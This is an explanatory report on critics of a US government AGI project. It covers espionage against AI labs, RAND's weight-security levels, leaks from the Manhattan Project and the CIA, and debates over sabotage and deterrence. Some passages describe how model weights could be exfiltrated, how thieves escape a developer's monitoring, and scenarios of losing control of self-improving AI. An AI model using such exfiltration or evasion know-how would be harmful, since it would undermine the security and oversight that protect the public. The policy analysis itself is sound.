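# Would a government AGI project stop espionage? The critics of nationalization

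## The proposal the critics reject: a government project to protect AI secrets

A government AGI project is a single state-led effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Its supporters mostly mean a US project, and they often compare it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Many of them expect it to go on to build superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do this work today. One of the main arguments for moving it under the state is that China can steal what the companies invent and only a government can prevent this.

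The best-known version of the argument comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people. He released a book-length essay, *Situational Awareness*, on June 4, 2024 (Kannegieter, *AI Timelines and National Security*, 2024). He argues for a government project in the chapters *Lock Down the Labs*, about espionage, and *The Project*, about what the government will do.

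### What a spy could take

The most obvious target is the weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. They are stored in a file on a server, and whoever copies the file can run the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the research organization RAND that Aschenbrenner calls the best public resource on the subject, cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. Running a model of that kind cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). A thief also escapes any restrictions and monitoring the developer had put in place.

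Spies can also target algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for training better models. Aschenbrenner estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, each year. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the RAND report, gives nearly the same rate for language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the computing required halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. At these rates, two years of secrets are equivalent to having a computing cluster eight to ten times larger, and four years to having one 60 to 100 times larger. Aschenbrenner estimates that American chip export controls raise Chinese labs' costs perhaps threefold, so one year of leaked methods could cancel their effect.

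That sum assumes the Chinese labs would not have found the methods themselves, but they do find some. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which came close to matching leading American models on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the computing power, partly through its own algorithmic work. They also note that a stolen training method is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, whereas stolen weights are useful immediately.

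Weights are easier to guard because the file is so large. RAND assumes it is terabytes in size, and at one megabyte a second, moving a single terabyte would take more than eleven days. A lab can keep the file on a few closely watched machines, cap the rate at which data leaves them, and have staff use the model through an interface that does not expose the weights.

None of this protects an idea. A method may fit in a few lines of code or in an engineer's head, and many people need to know it to do their jobs. Experts at a workshop that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held in 2025 said that some of the most valuable ideas in AI could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. They ranked human sources, including employees who talk too much, as the biggest worry. The main remedy is compartmentalization, or splitting up the knowledge so that no employee holds all of it. AI researchers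 often need to combine findings from several areas, so compartmentalization hampers a lab more than locking up a file does.

The two kinds of secret also need protection at different times. Aschenbrenner argues that stealing GPT-4's weights without the methods behind them would have done little for China, and that guarding weights becomes vital only as AGI gets close. But the methods that labs were inventing in 2024 could go into every later model, including AGI, so he wants strong protection for methods years before weights need the same. This is a problem for his proposal, because a government project that starts late can guard the final weights but cannot recover methods that have already leaked. He recognizes this, and it is one reason he wants the government to step in early.

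### RAND's five security levels

RAND researchers interviewed about thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. They listed 38 ways to steal an AI model's weights and defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop.

| Level | What it should stop | Typical attackers | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication, internal security reviews |
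| SL2 | Most opportunistic professional attacks | Skilled individual hackers, or capable groups making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Copy-resistant access to weights, two independent layers of defense |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Agencies able to run such operations over 100 times a year | Hardware limits on outgoing data, integrity tests for staff, four layers |
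| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations those states care about most | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence, eight layers |

Even SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, does not guarantee protection against China's best effort. RAND writes that a system at SL1 through SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but only that one "could plausibly" claim this of a system at SL5.

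In 2024, RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and estimated that developing and installing the critical measures might take, say, five years, or until 2029. Implementing them all would "likely require assistance from the national security community." The 2026 sequel reaches a similar view on algorithmic secrets, for which it defines a parallel scale. The top two levels of that scale call for measures such as shielded facilities, government-standard vetting, limits on researchers' travel and perhaps on-site living quarters. Some of these might be impossible without government involvement.

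Neither report concludes that the government has to run AI development. Assistance could mean background checks, intelligence about attackers or help with testing, and a company could receive all of these and stay private. The SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group of about 40 people, is already working on that assumption. One of its co-leaders said in a talk, *Security*, that it aims to make SL5 an option for American labs within three years.

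The experts RAND consulted also disagreed about how much security would be enough. Some thought SL3 measures would hold off any attacker. Others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If the pessimists are right, putting the government in charge would not help much either.

### Aschenbrenner's argument step by step

Aschenbrenner writes as an advocate and does not number his premises, but the reasoning in the two chapters comes to this:

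1. Superintelligence will decide military power.
2. Security at the private labs is too weak to stop a determined state from stealing it.
3. Only the government has the clearances, legal powers and expertise to fix that.
4. So development will move, and should move, into a state-led project.

In premise 1, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make the whole American arsenal obsolete, probably by the early 2030s, and thinks a lead of months could settle a war. Strategists call a lead this large a decisive military advantage, meaning that rivals, even nuclear powers, could no longer deter whoever held it. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would have to increase military capability very quickly to give such an advantage, because other states could keep pace with gradual gains. It would also have to undermine nuclear retaliation.

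Aschenbrenner most fears a theft just before that jump. If China copied a model able to do AI research by itself, it could use the copies to build better models and wipe out an American lead of any length. He argues that safety would suffer too, because a country can pause to fix a dangerous system if it is one or two years ahead, but not if it is only one or two months ahead.

Aschenbrenner had plenty of material to support premise 2 in 2024. Google DeepMind, which he thought was perhaps the best protected of the labs, rated itself at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4. Prosecutors charged a Google engineer who had taken AI code by pasting it into the Notes application on a company laptop, converting the notes to PDF files and uploading them. Aschenbrenner says the engineer was caught only because he was careless afterwards. He also reports, less specifically, that researchers discussed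 secrets at San Francisco parties. He forecast that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. The public record cannot settle whether they did, because national security experts told RAND's researchers that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

He also argues that the labs did not fix this themselves because strict security slows research, and a lab that accepts a 10% slowdown alone may lose to competitors who do not. The country would gain if every lab accepted it, since research at 90% speed with secrets intact is better than research at full speed with everything stolen. The size of the slowdown is uncertain. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that security good enough to stop a state would slow research a lot, including safety research.

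The argument depends most on premise 3, but the evidence for it is weaker. Aschenbrenner says a company lacks the authority to put employees through intense vetting and threaten leakers with prison, military-grade protection for data centers, and the knowledge of the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service. These are real differences, but for his claim that only a government project would be enough, he relies on one unnamed security expert. The expert estimated that even after a private crash program, China could probably still steal AGI weights if it made the theft its top priority, and that getting the odds down to single digits would take "more or less, a government project." Aschenbrenner gives no method or numbers to support the estimate.

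He also concedes that private firms could probably resist ordinary economic espionage. He cites quantitative trading firms, whose staff could give away the whole business in an hour's conversation but mostly do not. He admits that the government's own security record is imperfect, but argues that only the government has a chance against an all-out espionage effort.

Aschenbrenner has other reasons for wanting a government project besides preventing espionage. He does not want a chief executive in sole command of the most powerful weapon in the world, and he doubts that competing startups would slow down for safety. But he thinks security is "in some sense" enough by itself to make the project necessary, and this report examines that argument.

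### Prediction, advice and the shape of the project

Aschenbrenner describes his main claim as "not normative, but descriptive." He predicts that officials in Washington will become frightened as AI improves, perhaps after discovering Chinese spies inside the labs, and that some form of government project will be running by late 2026, 2027 or 2028. He leaves open whether the project will be any good.

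Aschenbrenner also gives plenty of advice in the chapter, calling the project the only sane option and saying that an early start would be better than a late one. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* fairly describes him as someone who "both calls for and expects" a new Manhattan Project. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a sharper objection. It argues that his account is not descriptive at all, because telling a government that it is in a race for survival makes the race more likely. Critics' evidence that a project would leak counts against his advice to start one, but not against his forecast that Washington will, because governments start many projects that fail.

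He expects the government to form a joint venture with the AI labs and the big cloud computing providers, on terms like those between the Pentagon and Boeing or Lockheed Martin, rather than seize the companies. The labs would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would pay, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Companies could pursue civilian uses later. He allows that the project might turn into literal nationalization. Even the joint venture would count as nationalization in the broad sense, which includes state control through contracts and orders.

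Five months after the essay appeared, an official advisory body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, backed the idea. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all twelve commissioners approved, opened its list of recommendations with a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The report recommended that Congress authorize the executive branch to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and that the Pentagon give the AI supply chain its highest priority rating for defense orders. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios in *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the program would have to work through contracts with companies, as he said the Apollo program and the original Manhattan Project had.

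But the recommendation is about getting to AGI first, not about espionage, and it sets no security standard for the companies that would receive the money. Congress could carry it out in full and leave the labs as easy to steal from as before. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) does address security. It draws on a year of research into how a national project could work and how it could fail, including interviews with more than 100 specialists, some of them former state hackers. It concludes that setting up and securing such a project "wouldn't be easy."

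### Where the critics break the argument

Opponents of the project make three separate claims, and each breaks the argument in a different place.

**A government project would leak anyway.** Premise 3 assumes that the government can keep out a determined state and that the labs cannot. Critics who expect leaks deny that the government can, though they can accept that superintelligence will be decisive and that the labs are insecure. Aschenbrenner's own list of what hackers have achieved includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government, and the Soviet Union had spies inside the original Manhattan Project.

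**A project that did not leak would invite attack.** This objection accepts all three premises but denies that the government *should* therefore start the project. Katzke and Futerman argue from premise 1 that if superintelligence would end nuclear deterrence, China and Russia would have reason to sabotage or bomb American data centers before anyone finished building it. Good security does not remove that reason and may strengthen it, because a rival that cannot steal the technology has fewer ways to avoid defeat. A program that size would also be visible even if its methods stayed secret. Aschenbrenner foresees attacks on data centers too, but treats them as another reason to put the government in charge.

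**Private labs with government help could be about as secure as a government project.** The critics reject the other half of premise 3, that the labs are beyond fixing, so they don't accept that needing the government's help means needing a government project. Aschenbrenner himself writes that adequate security will "only be possible with government help," and RAND used the word "assistance." Because his project would run largely on contracts, the two sides may be closer than their language suggests, though they still disagree about whether the labs should merge and who should give the orders. But better security at private labs would not remove the danger of attack, because a rival that feared superintelligence would have as much reason to strike a company's data center as a government's.

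## Would a government project keep its secrets?

Some critics think China would infiltrate a government project much as Aschenbrenner fears it infiltrates private labs. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the most direct case. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI when the paper came out. They agree with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence could let one state dominate all the others, and they want Washington closely involved in AI. But one of their headings reads "Superpower-Proof Information Security Is Implausible."

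### The cost of keeping out a superpower

Their first reason is that closing every route open to a superpower's spies "could take years of extreme focus," and American AI would fall behind in the meantime. RAND similarly guessed that SL5 would take about five years. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI spoke to a security expert who often works with the labs. He thought even SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years, and that SL5 would almost certainly need new data centers built from the ground up.

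The second reason is staff. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and many of the others would struggle to get a security clearance. Removing the Chinese nationals en masse would send them abroad, where they could work for competitors. Everyone who stayed would have to move to an isolated site to limit their contact with outsiders. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that all this would be "ineffective, self-destructive," and more likely to provoke rivals.

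They give no source for the share of Chinese nationals. A senior researcher at a leading lab told the Harrises that "well over 50%" of its researchers were born abroad and that a "pretty high portion" of employees were Chinese nationals. This is consistent with their claim, but it is one anonymous person's impression of one lab.

If the numbers are roughly right, these points justify the word "self-destructive" but not "ineffective", because a security measure can be ruinously expensive and still work. Some of the experts RAND interviewed believed that a leading state would get through any defense, but others disagreed. The work may also be possible even if it takes years. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who was lead author of RAND's report on model weights, proposes a national effort to reach that level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to define the level as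 requirements for data centers. The word "implausible" therefore rests partly on a forecast that AI will become dangerous before anyone can finish the work.

### Why they settle for stopping terrorists

Hendrycks and colleagues would rather make the labs secure against well-funded terrorist groups and against insiders who leak out of conviction, such as an employee who thinks everyone should have access to powerful AI. They argue that governments can deter one another, whereas terrorists are less predictable and far more likely to build biological weapons. Once someone posts a model's weights online, nobody can take them back. China would have its own reasons to keep a stolen model away from terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the superpowers compete in making chips and drones instead of each trying to be the only state with capable AI.

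They disagree with Aschenbrenner about what is worth protecting. He wants security so that the United States stays ahead, while they think that trying to be the only country with advanced AI is itself dangerous. Someone who regards a Chinese superintelligence as the worst possible outcome has little reason to accept their lower target.

The lower target also depends on what happens after a theft. A state that stole a model could lose it to somebody else, or one of its companies could publish a model built with the stolen methods. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an international ban on publishing the weights of any AI with the skills of an expert virologist. That would help, but China would have to agree to it.

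Hendrycks equates the target with SL3 or SL4, but only SL3 fits RAND's definitions, since SL4 is meant to stop state hackers. SL4 may still be defensible. Intelligence officials told the Harrises that stopping terrorist and criminal groups would take many of the measures in SL4 and SL5, because states often train or back such groups.

A co-leader of the SL5 Task Force guessed in *Security* that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on parts of SL4. If that is right, reaching SL3 would require little more than the companies already plan, while reaching SL4 could take another two years of work.

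### Who would pass the vetting

Katzke and Futerman doubt that any amount of equipment can stop people from leaking secrets, whether by mistake, for a bribe, under threat or on principle. They add that scientists' views about superintelligence keep changing. Presumably someone could join the project as an enthusiast, come to think it was a disaster and leak its secrets. The obvious precautions are cutting computers off from outside networks (air-gapping) and watching the staff closely, but both might put off the best researchers.

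Barring Chinese nationals would not stop China from spying on the project either. Former officials told the Harrises that Chinese intelligence pressures people, including American citizens of Chinese descent, through their relatives and property in China. A project that tried to exclude everyone with such ties would face constitutional obstacles and lose many more researchers.

*America's Superintelligence Project* also weakens one of Aschenbrenner's reasons for wanting the government in charge, which is that a company cannot match its security clearances. Security professionals told the Harrises that the Top Secret clearance process is too slow and misses information the government could easily get. An expert in background checks said that a criminal record in one county may go unnoticed if the person moves across the country. The Harrises think a good private firm could do the job better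 and much faster, although the government would still have to give labs the legal authority to hire and fire based on the results.

They are more hopeful about recruitment. They say many AI researchers see superintelligence as a calling and would put up with a remote site and constant monitoring rather than miss the chance to work on it. They would also expand an existing program that lets US national laboratories employ foreigners. The Manhattan Project offers some precedent for employing foreigners. Enrico Fermi, who built the first nuclear reactor for the project in 1942, was still an Italian citizen and was officially an enemy alien for most of that year.

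The United States has also done what Hendrycks and colleagues warn against. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at Caltech, lost his clearance in 1950 because officials suspected him of being a communist. He left for China in 1955 and later led its missile program. AI researchers whom a project turned away would remember years of unpublished methods, and no security level could stop them from taking that knowledge elsewhere.

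### What the atomic spies were worth

Katzke and Futerman support their doubts with a single historical example, the Manhattan Project, which leaked key information to the Soviet Union. The information came from the laboratory at Los Alamos, even though the Army guarded the gates and censored the mail there. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with the British team, gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Theodore Hall, an American physicist who had arrived at 18, separately told the Soviets about implosion, the method of squeezing the plutonium core with explosives. David Greenglass, an Army machinist, gave them rough sketches of parts for the explosive charges. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was nearly a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki.

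None of the three was a Soviet citizen. British security officers had cleared Fuchs, and the Americans took their word for it.

Historians usually think the spies saved the Soviet Union one to two years. David Holloway, who wrote a standard history of the Soviet bomb, judged that the Soviet Union could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without them. Even with the design, the Soviets had to obtain uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium, which took most of the time. The United States therefore had the bomb to itself for four years despite one of the worst leaks in its history.

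What the atomic spies stole is a fairly close parallel to training methods, since both are only part of what a thief needs, so their case is some comfort about the theft of methods. It is almost no comfort about the theft of weights, because taking a finished model's weights is more like stealing a finished bomb, though the thief still needs chips to run the model.

The same project kept its secret from Germany. German physicists in British custody at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima. Many of the scientists at Los Alamos had fled Hitler and few people there wanted to help him, while the Soviet Union was an ally with sympathizers on the staff. Because the physical security was the same in both cases, the difference supports Katzke and Futerman's emphasis on people. It suggests that a project's secrecy would depend heavily on what its researchers thought of the project.

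The later American record is mixed too. The Air Force flew the F-117 stealth fighter from 1981 and did not admit that it existed until November 1988, though journalists had guessed. But the intelligence agencies have lost some of their most sensitive material. In 2016 a CIA programmer, Joshua Schulte, took a large collection of the agency's hacking tools, which WikiLeaks began publishing the next year. An internal CIA review found that users had shared administrator passwords and that the loss could be as large as 34 terabytes. RAND assumes that a leading AI model takes up terabytes, so size alone would not have prevented the theft of one. The reviewers wrote that the CIA might never have noticed the loss if a foreign state had taken the files and not published them.

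The National Security Agency, whose expertise Aschenbrenner wants for the labs, lost some of its own hacking tools. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published them in 2016 and 2017. North Korean hackers then built one into WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers in hospitals and companies around the world.

These cases show that government ownership doesn't guarantee secrecy. Staff in the CIA's hacking unit had security clearances and worked under the threat of prison, but they still shared passwords. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases, because secrets that were kept and thefts that went undetected are both missing from the record.

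### The reply: a project only has to slow the spies down

Supporters of a project can accept almost all of this. They need to keep a secret only until the United States has made use of its lead. A training method loses value as the labs find better ones. If the computing needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, a thief who gets each method eight months late needs about twice the computing power of the lab that invented it. Strong security also forces spies to use their rarest techniques and risk exposing their best agents, so they can steal less often. The four-year American monopoly on the bomb supports this argument, because the delay was worth having even though the secret got out.

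*America's Superintelligence Project* makes the strongest case for acting quickly. The Harrises write that all the leading American labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated," meaning by the Chinese Communist Party, an assessment they got from a former defense official with long experience in counterintelligence. In their earlier research, lab insiders said that state hackers were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher described a running joke that his lab was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because of all the spying.

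A former OpenAI researcher also told the Harrises about two security flaws. One gave access to the weights of the company's most valuable model, and he thought the other would have let any employee copy weights out unnoticed. He said managers knew about both and left them unfixed for months. The Harrises advise Americans to assume that Beijing knows every algorithmic secret the labs have today, but they call this "a bad reason to keep leaking" the next ones.

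Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence because the sources are anonymous and the published text has long redactions. The Harrises also say that security at most labs has improved somewhat. Still, so many people with direct experience gave similar accounts that it would be rash to dismiss the evidence.

The Harrises want the state much more deeply involved, whether or not there is a national project. Intelligence agencies would help design the chips and buildings. Any such project would also have a counterintelligence team to hunt for foreign spies and run operations against them abroad. Special forces and intelligence veterans repeatedly told the Harrises that a project relying on defense alone would fail. This is a better argument for government control than the one about clearances, because a company has no legal power to run operations against a foreign intelligence service.

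But the Harrises also explain why the government would find the job hard. Much of the equipment in American data centers comes from China, and some parts have no other supplier. One Taiwanese company makes about 70% of the small chips that supervise servers. These chips keep running when the server is off, and the Harrises expect China to target them. Several teams have studied whether existing data centers could reach the necessary standard, and have tentatively concluded that they could not. A project that took over the labs' current buildings would inherit these weaknesses.

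Most of the energy, defense and security specialists the Harrises asked, including some in government, also doubted that the government could run such a project well day to day. The Harrises propose a partnership with the labs, in which officials would supervise at a high level and oversee security, control of the AI and the chain of command.

### When the delay is worth the cost

Whether slowing the spies is worthwhile depends on how much it slows the researchers. As a rough rule, hardening a lab pays only if

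*fall in the chance of theft × months of lead a theft would cost > months lost to hardening.*

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose strict security slows research by 10% for two years, a delay of 2.4 months, and cuts the chance of a serious theft from 90% to 40%, a fall of 50 percentage points. If the pessimists among RAND's experts are right, the fall might be only 10 points. The table shows how many months of lead strict security would save on average, for comparison with the 2.4-month delay.

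| Fall in the chance of theft | Theft would cost a 3-month lead | Theft would cost a 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 1.5 months saved | 12 months saved |
| 10 points | 0.3 months saved | 2.4 months saved |

With a lead of three months, hardening loses more time than it saves, even if it works well. With a lead of two years, it saves much more time than it loses if it works well, and only breaks even if the pessimists are right. At a 50-point fall, the break-even lead is just under five months. That lead would rise to a year if moving to a remote site and losing staff delayed the project by six months instead of 2.4.

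Published estimates of the real lead fall on both sides of five months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long models that anyone can download take to match the best closed models' earlier scores. On December 3, 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap between open and closed models since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* gives four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. The private benchmarks may be more accurate because it is harder to train a model to do well on them.

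All these figures compare released models. American labs have stronger unreleased models, so their true lead is longer, though Chinese labs may be holding models back too. The rule also gives every month equal weight, whereas Aschenbrenner thinks a few months just before superintelligence could decide everything. If he is right, hardening could be worthwhile even when it loses more months than it saves, provided it protects those final months.

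A short lead may be a result of poor security. If the Harrises are right about the labs, years of theft have reduced the lead to three months, and better security would let it grow. Stopping the spies would add much less if Chinese companies got this close mostly through their own research. DeepSeek's algorithmic work shows that at least some of the catching up came from such research, but nobody has published a way to separate its effect from that of theft.

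## If the secrets were kept, would rivals attack the project?

Katzke and Futerman argue that if the government did keep Chinese spies out of the project, the United States would face a different danger. China could no longer use espionage, its easiest way of keeping pace with the American project, and so would have more reason to use force.

The dilemma rests on two assumptions taken from the people who want to race. One is Aschenbrenner's premise that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments are rational, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do. There is no attempt to prove that superintelligence is coming or that it would win wars. Anyone who rejects these assumptions can ignore the dilemma, but also gives up the main reason for starting the project.

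China has an obvious reason not to attack American data centers, since doing so would risk nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman answer that China might expect that a limited cyber or conventional attack would not escalate, and might prefer that risk to permanent insecurity. They cite a war game about advanced AI in which players who had fallen behind regularly started direct military conflicts. Players in a game lose nothing if the war turns nuclear, so this is weak evidence about what a real government would do.

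### Three ways to race without a war

Katzke and Futerman see only three conditions under which the United States could race without a serious risk of war, and they reject all three.

China and Russia might not have realized what superintelligence would mean. Katzke and Futerman reply that the United States would then have no reason to race, since nobody would be racing against it. But a government might still have reason to race, to get well ahead before its rivals understood the stakes. The premise may be roughly true. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay from early 2026, cites reports that Chinese experts see no moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. But a huge American project with superintelligence as its stated goal might change their minds.

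The United States could instead mislead its rivals about how far it had got. Katzke and Futerman think China would notice the construction, the electricity use, the supply chains and the movements of researchers. These would reveal that the project existed and how big it was, but not how capable its models were. A rival relying on these signs might react too late or attack too early.

Finally, China might think its own chances of winning were good enough that an attack was not worth the risk. That requires a very close race, in which the United States would not have the spare time for safety that Aschenbrenner wants a lead to provide. If China is only months behind, this condition is the closest to the present situation, but a project that stopped all leaks could end the close race.

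### How much trust would restraint need?

Supporters of a project often accept that a race is dangerous but think it is unavoidable, because each side would cheat on any agreement to hold back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma: each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think the superpowers face a trust dilemma instead. Both sides do best if both hold back, and each wants to race only if it expects the other to race. They illustrate it with these payoffs, the American one first in each cell:

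| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Katzke and Futerman's paper prints the two mixed cells the other way round. If the row player's number comes first, as is usual, the printed numbers make holding back the better choice whatever the other side does, so there would be no dilemma. They probably swapped the cells by mistake, because they describe a game in which a mutual race is also stable.

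Let *p* be the chance, in Washington's view, that China holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p* to the United States on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when 10*p* > 1 + *p*, that is, when *p* is more than one in nine. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be far from perfect and still support a treaty.

The result depends heavily on the numbers, which they chose only as an illustration. They describe being at a rival's mercy as the worst thing that can happen to a state, yet in their table it scores only one point lower than a mutual race. If holding back alone scored −10 instead of 0, Washington would need to be 58% sure that China would hold back too. If racing alone scored more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust would be enough.

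Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a rational state builds superintelligence despite the risk. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it regards Chinese dominance as at least as bad as losing control, it will build. It would hold back only if something, such as a treaty with inspections, brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%.

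*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) works out when each kind of game applies. In its model, two states choose whether to race or to pause for safety. A state that pauses moves more slowly but can still win. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which is a catastrophe for both. The table applies the paper's formulas to two evenly matched states that expect the winner to take everything and are fairly sure superintelligence is possible.

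| Harm of losing control, as a multiple of the value of winning safely | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause |

Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma is the middle row. Whether the superpowers are in that dilemma depends on how bad their leaders think losing control would be, which the model does not show. A large lead also changes the game. If the leading state has a 90% chance of winning at equal effort, and losing control is twice as bad as winning is good, it pauses and the other state races. The model also leaves out war. If a state that raced could expect an attack, racing would be less attractive than these figures suggest.

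### Sabotage as the expected response

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any serious bid for AI dominance. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. In their view, rivals have reason to act whether or not the leading state can control its AI, because losing control would endanger everyone and keeping it would let that state dominate the others. Nuclear powers deter each other by threatening to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM states threaten to sabotage a rival's project before it is finished.

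Rivals' responses could escalate from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centers, and then wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary.

They cite the AGI Manhattan Project that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended as an example of a bad plan. They picture the government sending the country's AI chips to a desert compound, where satellites could easily see it and one attack could cripple it. They expect trouble even if nobody attacks. If the project outpaced China and kept control of its AI but never produced superintelligence, the balance of power would hardly change, but Beijing would still treat the attempt as a severe escalation.

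As precedents, they cite the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials who seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. For sabotage that did happen, they cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

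In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity." They also expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a state might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. Tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would add to the danger.

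### Why spying could keep the peace

If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, Chinese espionage is partly useful to the United States. A government that can see into a rival's project can tell whether it is dangerous and has less need to act on rumors. Hendrycks and colleagues list espionage among the things that make MAIM more stable, which helps explain their warning that extreme security would provoke rivals.

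Theft can calm a rival too, because it narrows the gap between them. Hendrycks and colleagues put the theft of model weights on the same rung of the ladder as covert sabotage. A reader commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) explains that stealing weights is arguably a way of maiming a project, since states fear the gap. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of MAIM, warns that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

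Delaney (2025) argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not want data centers to reach SL5, the top security level. With weaker security, other countries could see more and their cyberattacks would be more effective, so they would be less likely to turn to missiles. On this view, the presence of Chinese intelligence in every leading lab, which the Harrises describe as a scandal, would be helping to prevent a war.

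This advice has limits. A spy whose reports reassure Beijing can also identify targets for an attack, and the weaknesses that let spies in may also let in criminals. Stolen weights may not reassure China, because it has fewer chips to run them on. Inspectors could replace spies as a source of information, but they would not close the gap between the two countries. If they confirmed that an American project was about to succeed and that nobody could steal from it, China would have more reason to attack.

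### Would the threat of sabotage work?

Wildeford and Delaney object that MAIM lacks the clear red line of nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and a state could keep adding chips without ever taking a step big enough to provoke an attack. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that reliably observing rivals' AI projects is also harder than MAIM's inventors admit, and a very secure project would make it harder still.

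Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the line can be drawn at a large population of AIs designing their own successors without human help. They add that a vague line can still deter. Nobody knows exactly how large a cyberattack on the American power grid would provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has tried to find out. But AI research may become fully automated gradually. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages have arguably begun, since AI coding agents already do much of the engineering.

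The line would also be useless if a project could cross it and reach superintelligence before anyone reacted. In *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, David Abecassis worried that getting from the line to superintelligence might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months or years.

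Another objection is that the threat of sabotage might not deter a state. In an early critique, the RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr pointed out that a state loses its program whether it gives in or a rival sabotages the program. It might as well carry on and hope the rival doesn't attack. Sabotage might also only delay the work, because a state can rebuild a data center or train its models elsewhere.

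Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even if it only slows a determined state down. Such a state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and its refusal to negotiate would show rivals what it intended. This is a reasonable defense of sabotage as a way to buy time, but it concedes that sabotage may not deter such a state. To deter a state that values superintelligence enough to keep trying, rivals would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the program, which means escalating towards war.

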